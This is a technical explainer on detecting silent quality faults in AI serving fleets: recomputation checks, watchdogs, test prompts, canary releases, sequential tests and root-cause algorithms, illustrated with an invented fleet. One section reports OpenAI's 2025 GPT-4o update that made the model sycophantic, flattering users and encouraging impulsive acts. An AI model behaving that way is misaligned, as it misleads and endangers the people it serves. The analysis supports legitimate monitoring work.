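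For two small models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting 8-bit storage of intermediate results took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Even 5,000 tokens is only about 17 answers of 300 tokens each, far fewer than are needed when scoring answers for correctness. However, detecting a difference doesn't show that it is harmful.

The researchers also simulated a sampling bug that chose 1% of tokens with equal probability from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates. The method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In a larger model running on two types of GPU, the average gap couldn't reliably distinguish the top-2 version from harmless variation between the GPUs. Giving more weight to rare large gaps helped, as did using the same hardware and software for both servers. An operator with several kinds of chip might therefore need a trusted server for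 each. The experiments used only NVIDIA GPUs, so they don't show how much variation to expect on TPUs or Trainium chips.

If the seed isn't available, the operator can calculate the average log probability that the trusted model gives to the chosen tokens and compare it with the average for healthy servers. Karvonen and colleagues found that this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples for some faults, including reduced precision. Another method compares compressed records of the model's internal numbers. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it can't check the random draw of tokens, so it could miss a fault like Anthropic's top-k bug.

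Recomputation can also reproduce a fault that occurred before the input reached the model. If Claude Code has deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning, a trusted server given the same damaged history will generate the same poor answer, and every token may match.

Later work tries to make such checks exact or usable by outsiders. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with whole numbers, so a full recomputation should match exactly. Checking a random sample of tokens takes less computation but can miss a fault. If 1% of tokens are wrong, a sample of 300 includes at least one wrong token about 95% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that checks like DiFR need the model's weights, the full input and the seed. The operator has all of these, but customers of a closed model don't. A cryptographic proof could convince those customers,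 but one of the most efficient systems takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the input. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims for a lighter check that doesn't require customers to run the model.

### Watchdogs that imitate real work

Ordinary software has a similar problem with tests that don't resemble its real work. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 failures in five widely used systems. Particular conditions in production, such as a corrupt message or a faulty disk, triggered 71% of them. Developers took a median of more than six days to diagnose a failure.

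The tool OmegaGen reads a program's source code and generates watchdogs, small checkers that run alongside the program. It finds the parts of the program that run continuously and picks out the operations in them that are most likely to fail in production, such as writing to a disk or waiting for another machine. The watchdogs repeat those operations with copies of the program's current data, writing to a test file so that they don't damage the real one. They raise an alarm if an operation returns an error, takes too long or becomes much slower than usual.

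The researchers reproduced 22 real failures, and the watchdogs detected 20 of them, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. A simpler detector that called the program's internal functions with made-up requests found 3, and four kinds of conventional detector together found 14. The comparison may somewhat favour the watchdogs, since the researchers built the other detectors themselves and seven of the failures came from the study that had guided the watchdogs' design. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%. Under heavy load, up to about 1% of checks caused false alarms, but repeating a failed check before raising the alarm brought this below 0.1%.

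An AI operator could make test prompts resemble real requests without reading users' private messages. A program could record features of recent requests, such as their length, tools, settings and number of turns, and build test prompts that have the same features and known answers. The tests would then change as customers' habits changed.

The watchdogs were weak at catching silent failures, which produce wrong results without an error. These made up 15% of the failures in the study and are a central problem for AI services. Lou later introduced Oathkeeper, a tool that uses past failures to look for new silent ones. An AI operator can similarly turn each incident into a permanent test, such as one that resumes a session after an hour.

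Lou and colleagues also note that if a storage system spreads files across machines to balance load, the watchdog's test file may end up on a healthy machine while the real file is on a faulty one. Similarly, a test prompt that isn't pinned to a route may reach a healthy server while a user's prompt goes to a faulty one.

### Limits of test prompts

A list of routes goes out of date whenever engineers add a server group or start an experiment. If one group in the invented fleet is missing from the list, 20,000 requests a day go through a group that nobody tests. Operators can reduce this risk by building the list from recent traffic and flagging any route that carries users' requests but no test prompts.

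Test prompts also become less useful over time. A better model may eventually answer nearly all of them correctly, even with a mild fault. The correct answers to some prompts change, such as the latest version of a programming library. If the prompts leak into a model's training data, the model may answer correctly from memory even when its reasoning is impaired. Replacing some prompts every month helps, if the operator runs the old and new sets together for a while to compare their scores.

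Sending the same prompt every hour can make a test less useful, because the prompt cache may let the server skip most of the input processing. A random line at the start of the prompt makes the server process the whole input, but doesn't test the cache, so the operator needs both kinds of test. Both need to run at busy and quiet times, because some faults depend on how many requests the chip processes together.

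The system may treat test traffic differently from users' requests. If tests have high priority, they will get through even when a busy fleet is rejecting customers' requests. Exempting tests from usage limits, filters or account checks can hide other faults. Sending tests from ordinary customer accounts reduces these differences, but a test still skips the router's normal choice if the operator pins it to a group.

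## Releasing changes to a small share of traffic first

A canary release tests a change on a small share of real requests rather than on test prompts. Waze, the navigation app company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents in its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Canary releases can't help with faults that no release causes, such as a chip wearing out.

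### From release to rollback

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical fleet wants to change the system prompt. It uses the new version for 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests a day, and compares the results with those of a control group on the old version.

A smaller share exposes fewer customers to a fault but makes the fault harder to see on a graph of the whole service. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a change that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. With a 5% canary, only 1% of all requests fail. The operator therefore has to record which version answered each request and graph the two versions separately.

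Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for a release tool that Netflix and Google built, advises against using the rest of the fleet as the control group. It recommends starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary, in the same number, and giving them the same type and amount of traffic. A newly started server has an empty cache, while one that has run for weeks may be short of memory, and neither difference is caused by the change. Comparing the same servers before and after a release is riskier still, because an operator who releases on a Monday would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

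Next the operator chooses which measures to compare. For an AI service, these could include error codes, response times, refusals, tokens per task and the success rate on a sample of scored answers. Google suggests ranking the candidates by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping a dozen at most. Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a harmless release is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

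*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the decision for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The service returns only "pass" or "fail", and one failed check fails the whole release. To limit false alarms, it records how often each check has failed in similar past releases and ignores failures that are normal for that system. But if an engineer keeps retrying a bad release, the service eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal. Some staff have also ignored a failed canary and released broken software.

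The waiting period depends partly on how often a team releases, because a team that releases 20 times a day can't wait as long as one that releases weekly. Google's service needs at least five minutes of data, but some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night would miss them. Each measure also has to cover a period no longer than the canary. In a 30-minute canary, a count of errors over the past hour includes errors from before the canary began.

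If the canary passes, the operator sends it a larger share of traffic and repeats the comparison. Early stages can rely on clear signs such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages have enough traffic for noisier measures. If the canary fails, the router sends its traffic back to the old version, but any bad answers remain in users' conversations and may influence later answers.

The canary and control groups usually share databases, networks and other equipment. A bad canary can overload these and slow the control group too, so the comparison may show no difference. Google therefore recommends checking both groups against fixed targets as well as against each other.

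### Assigning requests, users or server groups

The table shows three ways the operator can choose the canary's traffic: 1% assigned by request, 1% assigned by user, or a whole server group, which is 2% of the invented fleet.

| Assignment | Who gets the new version in a day | Faults it shows best | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By request | About 9,600 users, usually for one request each | Faults visible in a single answer, such as corrupted text | Faults that build up over a conversation |
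| By user | 1,000 users, for all ten of their requests | Lost history, bad defaults, changes in users' habits | Faults that depend on a server running only the new version |
| By server group | Everyone whose requests reach that group, 20,000 requests in all | Faults in chip software, memory, caching or batching | Faults that occur only on other hardware |

Assigning each request separately gives two groups with nearly the same mix of people and questions, but a conversation then switches between versions. If the new version makes a bad edit and the old version continues from it, some of the damage counts against the control group. Switching also interferes with prompt caching. When a canary changes the system prompt, the start of the input no longer matches what was cached on earlier turns, so the new version may look slow even if it would be just as fast if it served all traffic.

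Assignment by user keeps each conversation on one version, and it is the natural choice for software that people install, such as Claude Code. Its drawback is that one person's requests resemble each other, so 10,000 requests from 1,000 people contain less information than 10,000 from unrelated people. If each user sends $m$ requests and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $n$ requests are worth about

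$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten requests each and a correlation of 0.1, the canary's 10,000 requests are worth about 5,300.

Operators have to assign changes to compilers or chip software by server, because each machine runs only one version. A full group of servers is a better test than a few lightly used machines, since faults like Anthropic's top-k bug depend on batch size. But success on one group is only weak evidence that the change will work on groups with different chips. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so it would need at least one canary on each.

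Operators can also send copies of requests to the new version without showing users its answers, which Google calls traffic teeing. This protects users from the new version's mistakes and lets engineers compare both versions' answers to the same request. In a long conversation, though, the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so the copy doesn't show how a conversation with the new version would have gone.

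### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Engineers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they tend to check the canary repeatedly. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if they use it once, because each further check can produce another false alarm. With five equally spaced checks of two identical versions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%.

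Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian had seen developers at Netflix repeatedly run tests designed to be run once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), they measured how often this can raise false alarms. In 100 simulations, they drew data for both groups from the same distribution, so any alarm was false, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while the sequential test they recommend raised none.

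That test draws a band around each group's results. The band is wide enough that, with a chosen probability, it contains the true values at every look, however many there are. Using a result by the statisticians Howard and Ramdas, Lindon and colleagues set the distance from the measured value to the edge of the band at

$$\varepsilon_n(\alpha) = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en) + 0.8\ln(1612/\alpha)}{n}}$$

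where $n$ is the number of observations so far, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\alpha$ is the allowed false-alarm rate. With two groups, each band gets half of $\alpha$. For answers scored as good or bad, the operator stops the release as soon as the gap between the measured success rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ is larger than the two distances together:

$$|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2| > \varepsilon_{n_1}(\alpha/2) + \varepsilon_{n_2}(\alpha/2)$$

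After 200 answers per group, with $\alpha$ at 5%, each distance is about 20 percentage points, so only a gap of more than 39 points would stop the release. The bands narrow as more data arrive. The next table shows when the bands would separate, assuming that the measured gap equals the true gap and that the operator scores every answer in a 1% canary and an equally large control group.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Answers needed per group | Time in the invented fleet |
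|---|---|---|
| 50% | 190 | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 3,200 | 8 hours |
| 85% | 13,000 | 31 hours |
| 89% | 332,000 | 33 days |

A single planned test needs only about 200 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 80%. The sequential test needs 16 times as many, but it stops a disastrous release within half an hour without anyone deciding in advance when to look. It needs more answers partly because its bands work for any kind of measurement. A sequential test designed only for good-or-bad scores could use fewer.

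Lindon and colleagues designed the test to compare whole distributions because averages can hide harm to a minority. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits longer, and people with slow connections would notice. In one real canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in waiting times. The median wait had grown by between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

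Another Netflix canary had a bug that prevented films from starting on some devices. The test measured the time between successful starts and detected within about 11 seconds that they had become less frequent. Netflix's older method would have taken 30 minutes or more to find either problem. An AI operator could similarly count completed coding tasks. The count would fall if users gave up, even if every request returned a success code.

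The test also needs a rule for passing a release, since otherwise a healthy canary might run forever. The operator chooses the largest difference it will accept and stops the test once the bands rule out anything larger. If that limit is 5 points and the two groups score the same, the test takes about 13,000 answers per group, or a little over a day in the invented fleet.

### Matching faults to releases at Microsoft

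A large company usually has more than one release under way. Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 deployments a day in 2018, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one a day. When machines began to fail, engineers had to work out which update was responsible, if any. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to do this.

Azure's releases go through test, canary and pilot environments, then through increasingly large regions. Local monitors in each cluster already stopped a release when enough machines failed, but Huang and colleagues point out that these monitors miss problems that are minor in each cluster but severe across the fleet. Gandalf combines evidence from all clusters.

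It starts by grouping error messages into types and looking for types that have become unusually common. Each fault then votes for every update that its machine received before the fault, and vetoes every update that the machine received afterwards, since a later update can't have caused it. Gandalf adds up the votes in four periods after the update: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since. If $P_i$ is the number of votes in period $i$ and $B$ is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the update, the update's score is

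$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}$$

The sum includes only periods with more votes than vetoes. The weights $w_i$ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so early faults count most. Suppose there were 5 faults before an update, 40 in the first hour after it, and none later. Every period then has 40 votes, and the score is about 27. If all 40 faults had happened on the third day, only the two longest periods would count, and the score would be about 5. If there had been 38 faults before the update, the score would be negative, because the fault was already common.

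Gandalf also checks where the faults occurred, and rules out an update if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. Among the remaining updates, it selects the one with the highest score as the cause, giving less weight to old ones. A classifier trained on past cases then determines whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release. A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. A slower version covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

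Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on machines that host customers' virtual machines. About 92.4% of its alarms for these updates were correct, and it stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached production. Li and colleagues also report that it had 100% recall, meaning it caught every real fault, but they base this on no bad release having caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf may still have missed smaller faults.

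Gandalf raised 39 alarms across more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but recall is normally the share of real faults caught, which here is 37 of 39, or 94.9%. The higher figure matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is a much easier standard to meet.

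Some of the faults Gandalf caught were partial or slow to appear. An update to network software crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation because a script had skipped one hardware revision. Another update failed only in a region in the south of France, where it exposed an incompatibility with a different component. Gandalf stopped that release after it had affected three customer subscriptions. In a third case, engineers insisted that their update had not caused the faults and bypassed the alarm. Gandalf raised the alarm again at the next stage, and the engineers found that their update was the cause.

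Gandalf relies on data about crashes, error messages and performance, and it is less accurate when that data is poor. It missed two problems, one because logs were incomplete and the other because the software reported only a general timeout. An AI operator could use the same voting method, but would first need scored answers or some other record of bad answers.

### A fault that touches ten canary requests a day

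Suppose a new version in the invented fleet has a fault that appears only in one server group, and only for the 5% of requests that come from long-idle sessions. A 1% canary, assigned by request or by user, receives 10,000 requests a day, of which

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 10$$

meet both conditions. If the success rate for those requests falls from 90% to 80%, the canary gives one extra bad answer a day. Even if all ten fail, the canary's overall success rate falls by only 0.09 points, less than a third of the standard error from scoring all 10,000 answers. After full release, the same fault would reach 1,000 requests a day.

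Assigning by server group helps only if the canary happens to be the faulty group, in which case it receives 1,000 affected requests a day. With 50 groups, there is a 98% chance that it receives none.

At ten requests a day, collecting 200 would take 20 days, which is too slow for a team that releases every week. But a canary still has to run long enough to expose bugs that take time to appear. A 30-minute canary could not have caught the idle-session bug in Claude Code, because no session that started on the new version would have been idle for an hour. For changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

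Deliberately sampling rare cases is much faster. Each server group handles 1,000 requests a day from long-idle sessions. If the operator gives the new version to 200 of these in every group, the canary again has 10,000 requests a day, but 200 of them meet both conditions instead of ten. With an equal number of control requests, the operator has a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one day, although 50 separate comparisons also require a stricter alarm limit. The operator still needs a normal canary for ordinary sessions, which this sample excludes.

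Azure similarly deliberately includes different machine types, operating-system versions and workloads in its pilot stage, according to Huang and colleagues. The method works only for attributes that the operator records and thinks to combine. As with test prompts, covering every combination would take too many requests.

Employees who use the public version can notice problems that no measure covers. If 500 employees each sent ten requests a day, only about five requests a day would meet both conditions, too few for any statistical test. But an employee who sees the assistant forget its plan can describe what happened and let engineers read the whole conversation. This works only if employees use the same software as customers, as Anthropic learned from the idle-session bug.

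### When the trial group liked the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed a trial on a small number of users.

OpenAI tested such updates on mathematics, coding and conversation, and ran separate safety tests. Experienced staff also talked with the model to judge its behaviour, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

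The test scores looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

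A larger trial would not have helped. If people prefer flattering answers, more data only measures that preference more precisely. The update's training also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then used the same kind of rating as part of its evaluation, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

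The New York Times later reported that, according to four employees, users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes the passage. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. A return visit is ambiguous evidence, since someone may come back because the answers were useful or because they were flattering.

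The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that such trials can gradually change a model even if nobody trains it to keep users. If a company tries many updates and releases only those that raise return rates, it selects for models that bring people back, much as training reinforces answers with high scores. The argument depends on how much return rates count in the decision, and OpenAI's own account mentions patterns of use as only one of several measures.

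After the incident, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A simple test could describe a reckless plan that the user is excited about and check whether the model raises the obvious objections. The company also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. For some updates, it planned an earlier "alpha" phase with volunteers who give direct feedback. Volunteers are not a random sample of users, but they can report problems that OpenAI has not thought to measure.

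## Comparing groups within live traffic

Some faults begin without any release, and others get past the canary, so operators also compare groups within their live traffic. This traffic includes the long sessions, odd requests and old accounts that test prompts tend to leave out. The comparison also needs fewer scored answers to reveal a fault. In the invented fleet, an operator who scores 5,000 answers a day needs about 15 days on average to notice the fault in the overall success rate. Comparing the 50 server groups using the same daily sample usually reveals it in a day or two.

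### What to record with each request

The comparison depends on slices, which are subsets of traffic that share recorded attributes, such as requests from Japan on the newest version of an application. If the software doesn't record an attribute, analysts can't later divide the traffic by it.

| Attribute | A fault it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| Server group and hardware | Anthropic's corrupted output, which occurred only on TPU servers |
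| Region | A bad network link in one data-centre zone |
| Application version | The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning |
| Model that actually answered | GPT-5.5-mini in place of GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Session state, such as length and longest idle time | The same Claude Code bug, which appeared only after an idle hour |
| Plan and account flags | Codex's rerouting of suspected hackers |
| Experiment assignment | The display experiment that hid the Claude Code bug from staff |

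The software has to save these attributes while it handles the request, because by the time engineers investigate, the user may have changed plans and the server may be running different code. It also has to record what happened, which may differ from what the settings called for. For example, a log of the models that users selected would have looked normal while ChatGPT was moving some of those users to GPT-5.5-mini.

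Pandey and Singh warn that a silent failure in production can look like a vague, occasional loss of model quality that nobody can trace. Good records at least give engineers a place to start looking for the cause.

### A group's past and its peers

Healthy groups don't all have the same success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 82% of requests in Thai and 90% of other requests. A comparison with other languages would flag Thai every day. A comparison with last month avoids this, but it would flag every language if students everywhere started asking harder questions before their exams. The operator can combine the two comparisons:

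$$D = (\text{group now} - \text{group before}) - (\text{peers now} - \text{peers before})$$

If Thai falls from 82% to 76% while the other languages fall from 90% to 88%, then $D$ is $-6-(-2)$, or $-4$ points. The harder questions probably explain 2 points of the fall in Thai, and something else explains the other 4.

$D$ is noisier than a single success rate because it combines four measurements. It also can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If engineers misconfigured a server group on its first day, it has performed equally badly throughout, and only a comparison with similar groups will show the problem.

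### Fifty comparisons a day

Stratified sampling means dividing a population into groups and taking a separate sample from each. Here the operator scores 100 answers from each of the 50 server groups. A simple random sample of the invented fleet would include nearly the same number from each group, because the groups are equal in size. But if a group in a real fleet handled only 0.1% of the traffic, a simple random sample of 5,000 answers would include only about five from that group. Taking equal samples gives the operator enough answers from small groups, and the operator can still calculate the fleet's success rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic.

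A healthy group gives an average of 10 bad answers in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, while the faulty group averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4.

As with test prompts, 50 comparisons need a stricter limit than one. The Bonferroni correction sets it by dividing the acceptable chance of a false alarm, here 5% a day, by the number of comparisons, so each group gets 0.1%. On a bell curve, 0.1% of results lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so the limit is

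$$10 + 3.09 \times 3 \approx 19.3 \text{ bad answers}$$

The faulty group exceeds this limit on about 57% of days. If the operator pools two days of data, each group has 200 scored answers and the limit is about 33 bad ones. The faulty group then averages 40 bad answers and has an 89% chance of exceeding the limit.

The bell curve slightly overstates the chances of detection, because bad answers come in whole numbers. The lowest whole-number limits that keep each group's false-alarm rate below 0.1% are 21 bad answers in 100 and 35 in 200. With those limits, the chances of detection are about 44% and 83%.

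Bonferroni's limit is strict when a fault affects several groups, such as all those with the same chip software, because each group has to exceed it separately. The operator can instead limit the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that are actually healthy. In a procedure devised by the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, the operator first calculates each group's p-value, the probability that a healthy group would do at least as badly by chance. The operator ranks the $m$ groups from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last rank $k$ for which

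$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate, and then flags every group up to that rank. With 50 groups and $q$ at 5%, the first four limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the four worst groups have p-values of 0.0004, 0.0018, 0.0028 and 0.0039, and the rest are above 0.03, the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni flags only the first. For a single faulty group the procedure hardly helps, since the first limit is the same 0.1%.

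### Slow declines

A group may get slightly worse and stay that way without ever having one terrible day. If its success rate slips from 90% to 86%, the one-day test notices on only about 6% of days. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Each day the operator updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

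Here $x_t$ is the day's number of bad answers, $\mu$ is the normal number, and $k$ is an allowance, often half of the increase that the operator wants to catch. On an ordinary day the total falls, though never below zero. With $\mu$ at 10, $k$ at 2 and an alarm when the total exceeds 14, a week might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers in 100 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
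| Running total | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 17 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, although no single day comes close to the one-day limit of 19.3. With these settings, CUSUM takes about a week on average to detect a drop to 86%, compared with more than two weeks for the one-day test. Together, the 50 groups produce a false alarm every few weeks.

The baseline should come from a fixed period when the group was healthy. If the operator keeps recalculating it from the past month, the baseline will fall along with a slow decline, making the decline harder to detect.

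### Searching combinations of attributes

A fault may affect only one combination of attribute values, such as one application version on one kind of chip. Eight attributes with ten values each give 80 single values, 2,800 pairs and 56,000 triples. Counting combinations of every size, there are $11^8-1$ slices, or about 214 million. With 5,000 scored answers a day, each triple gets only about five on average, and among so many slices some will score very badly by chance.

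The right explanation may also be a set of several slices. One data set used in *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had five attributes, 15,324 combinations at the finest level, and $2^{75{,}888}$ possible explanations. Algorithms therefore need shortcuts, and one is to shrink the data first. *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment* (2019) describes merging log entries that are identical except for details such as the time and job number.

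In *Adtributor*, Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2014) describe an algorithm for finding why a metric has changed. They built it for an advertising system, where revenue might suddenly fall because of a broken data centre, a browser problem or an advertiser's smaller budget. The algorithm assumes that a single attribute explains the change. They found that this was nearly always true in about a year of alerts.

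It starts when a total, such as hourly revenue, differs too much from a forecast based on eight weeks of history. For each value $j$ of an attribute, such as "tablet" for device type, it calculates the share of the change that this value explains:

$$EP_j = \frac{A_j - F_j}{A - F}$$

$F$ and $A$ are the forecast and actual totals, and $F_j$ and $A_j$ are the parts that belong to value $j$. In an example from Bhagwan and colleagues, revenue is $50 instead of the expected $100. Data centre X normally brings in 94% of revenue and still does, so it accounts for $47 of the missing $50. Any fault that affected all data centres equally would give X the same share of the loss, so that share doesn't show that the fault is in X.

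The algorithm therefore also measures surprise, which is how much a value's share of the total has changed. If $p = F_j/F$ is the expected share and $q = A_j/A$ is the actual share, then

$$S_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(p \log\frac{2p}{p+q} + q \log\frac{2q}{p+q}\right)$$

For each attribute, the algorithm goes through the values from most to least surprising. It keeps those that explain more than 10% of the change and stops when they together explain more than 67%. Finally, it ranks the attributes by the total surprise of the values it kept and shows engineers the top three. With base-2 logarithms, the example gives:

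| Attribute | Values kept | Share of the fall explained | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | Mobile, tablet | 98% | 0.21 |
| Advertiser | Three of four | 102% | 0.04 |
| Data centre | X | 94% | 0 |

Phones and tablets went from half of revenue to 2%, which suggests that the system stopped showing ads on them. (The advertisers' share exceeds 100% because the fourth advertiser's revenue rose.)

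Bhagwan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 128 real anomalies and report 95% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it was anywhere in the top three. Without the surprise measure, accuracy was only 20%. The full algorithm ranked the right answer first in 85 cases (66%), including four in which the engineers had been wrong. It took three to five minutes, while the engineers had needed 73 minutes on average.

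The algorithm starts searching only after an alarm on the total, and the fault in the invented fleet moves the total by only 0.2 points, so an AI operator's search might never start. Success rates also don't add up the way revenue does. For ratios, the algorithm replaces one group's forecast numbers with its actual ones, leaves the other groups at their expected values, and measures how far the overall rate moves. In this calculation, a group with a normally low success rate can lower the overall rate just by getting more traffic.

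Later methods also search combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues' method, PSqueeze, assumes that a fault changes every affected slice by the same proportion. If a fault halves orders in Beijing, orders should halve for each of the city's internet providers. PSqueeze calculates how far each of the finest slices deviates from its forecast, clusters slices with similar deviations, and looks for the simplest description of each cluster. It tries single attributes first, then pairs and so on. If no description fits well, it reports that the cause may involve an unrecorded attribute.

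In tests on 5,400 simulated faults, PSqueeze took about ten seconds per fault and clearly beat the competing methods, while Adtributor found none of the causes that involved more than one attribute. The simulation favoured PSqueeze because its faults followed the method's own assumption. But PSqueeze also did best on 73 faults that the researchers introduced into a working test system without imposing that assumption. *RiskLoc* (2022) criticises an earlier version of PSqueeze for depending on accurate clusters with only one cause each.

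Small numbers are a bigger problem for AI services. If a slice normally has five bad answers, chance alone will often produce four or six, and PSqueeze can mistake that for a deviation. The operator could look for suspicious slices in plentiful data, such as retries and tool errors, then score new answers from those slices. The answers need to be new because the original ones may have made a slice look bad by chance.

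### Comparing servers and data-centre zones

Ordinary error counts are enough to find some regional faults. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* describes 50 servers spread over several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region. One server has a faulty disk and fails its customers' requests but still passes the load balancer's health checks. The overall error rate is 2%, and no alarm goes off.

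To find the server, the operator logs each request's result with the server's identity and ranks the servers by number of errors. In AWS's example, the faulty server has nearly 20 times as many errors as the others. An alarm goes off if one server produces at least 70% of all errors. The same rule works for zones if each log entry includes the zone. AWS says that 70% is only an illustration and that operators could use a statistical test instead.

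This kind of rule works when healthy servers produce almost no errors. It would fail in the invented fleet, where the faulty group produces 4,000 of the 102,000 bad answers, or 3.9%, so an alarm set at 70% or even 30% would never go off. The operator has to compare each group's share of bad answers with its normal share, which is 2%.

Some regional faults lie in the connections between servers. AWS gives the example of a network problem between two zones that breaks some connections from servers in the first zone to a database elsewhere. The servers, the load balancer and the database all pass their checks, but a log that includes the zone would still show the errors concentrated in the first zone. *Deepview* describes a more general approach, used in Microsoft's Azure cloud, that combines virtual disk failures across all the components the disks depend on. This approach exposed gray failures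 in storage and cut the time to detect incidents to under ten minutes.

### Evidence from callers

Programs that call a server often encounter faults that the server's own health check misses. They usually retry, use an older result or write the error in a private log, so the error doesn't reach the monitoring system. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents Panorama, a system that collects evidence of these faults from the calling programs.

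Panorama uses a tool that reads the source code, finds the places where one process or thread calls another, and adds code there to report successes and errors. Each report identifies the caller, the component it called and the operation. Panorama summarises each caller's recent reports, then takes a majority vote among callers for each type of operation. This prevents it from classifying a healthy server as faulty because of a problem with one caller.

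Panorama was tested on 15 real gray failures reproduced in four widely used systems, including ZooKeeper, and detected each one within 7 seconds. The existing detectors tested caught only one of the failures within five minutes, after 86 seconds. Panorama slowed the systems by less than 3%. During 25 hours of normal operation, its only false alarms came in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up.

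A caller that puts a request in a queue gets an immediate success, even if the program that should process the queue has stopped. Panorama initially missed a ZooKeeper failure for this reason. Huang and colleagues then changed it to treat such a request as pending until the reply arrives, and to count too many pending requests as a sign of failure. Majority voting also gave the wrong result when many callers were overloaded, because their reports outvoted the evidence that the server was healthy.

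AI applications could send similar reports. A coding assistant can detect an invalid tool instruction or code that doesn't compile, and report it along with the server group that produced it. But a plausible wrong answer causes no error in the calling program, so this method covers only some of the faults that matter.

### Moving traffic away and back

An alarm is a reason to look more closely. Suppose one group in the invented fleet is faulty on 5% of days. The one-day test then gives a true alarm on about 2.9% of days and a false alarm on about 4.9%, so most of its alarms are false. Sending 200 test prompts to each of two groups, the suspect one and a trusted one, can usually show whether the suspect group is faulty.

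If the retest confirms the fault, the router can send the group's traffic elsewhere, and the other 49 groups each take about 2% more. Emptying one of three equal zones is harder, because the other two each have to take 50% more. AWS notes that customers can also wait for the problem to end or move to another region, but a move between regions can lose recent data. AWS also advises limiting how many servers an automatic rule can remove in a short time.

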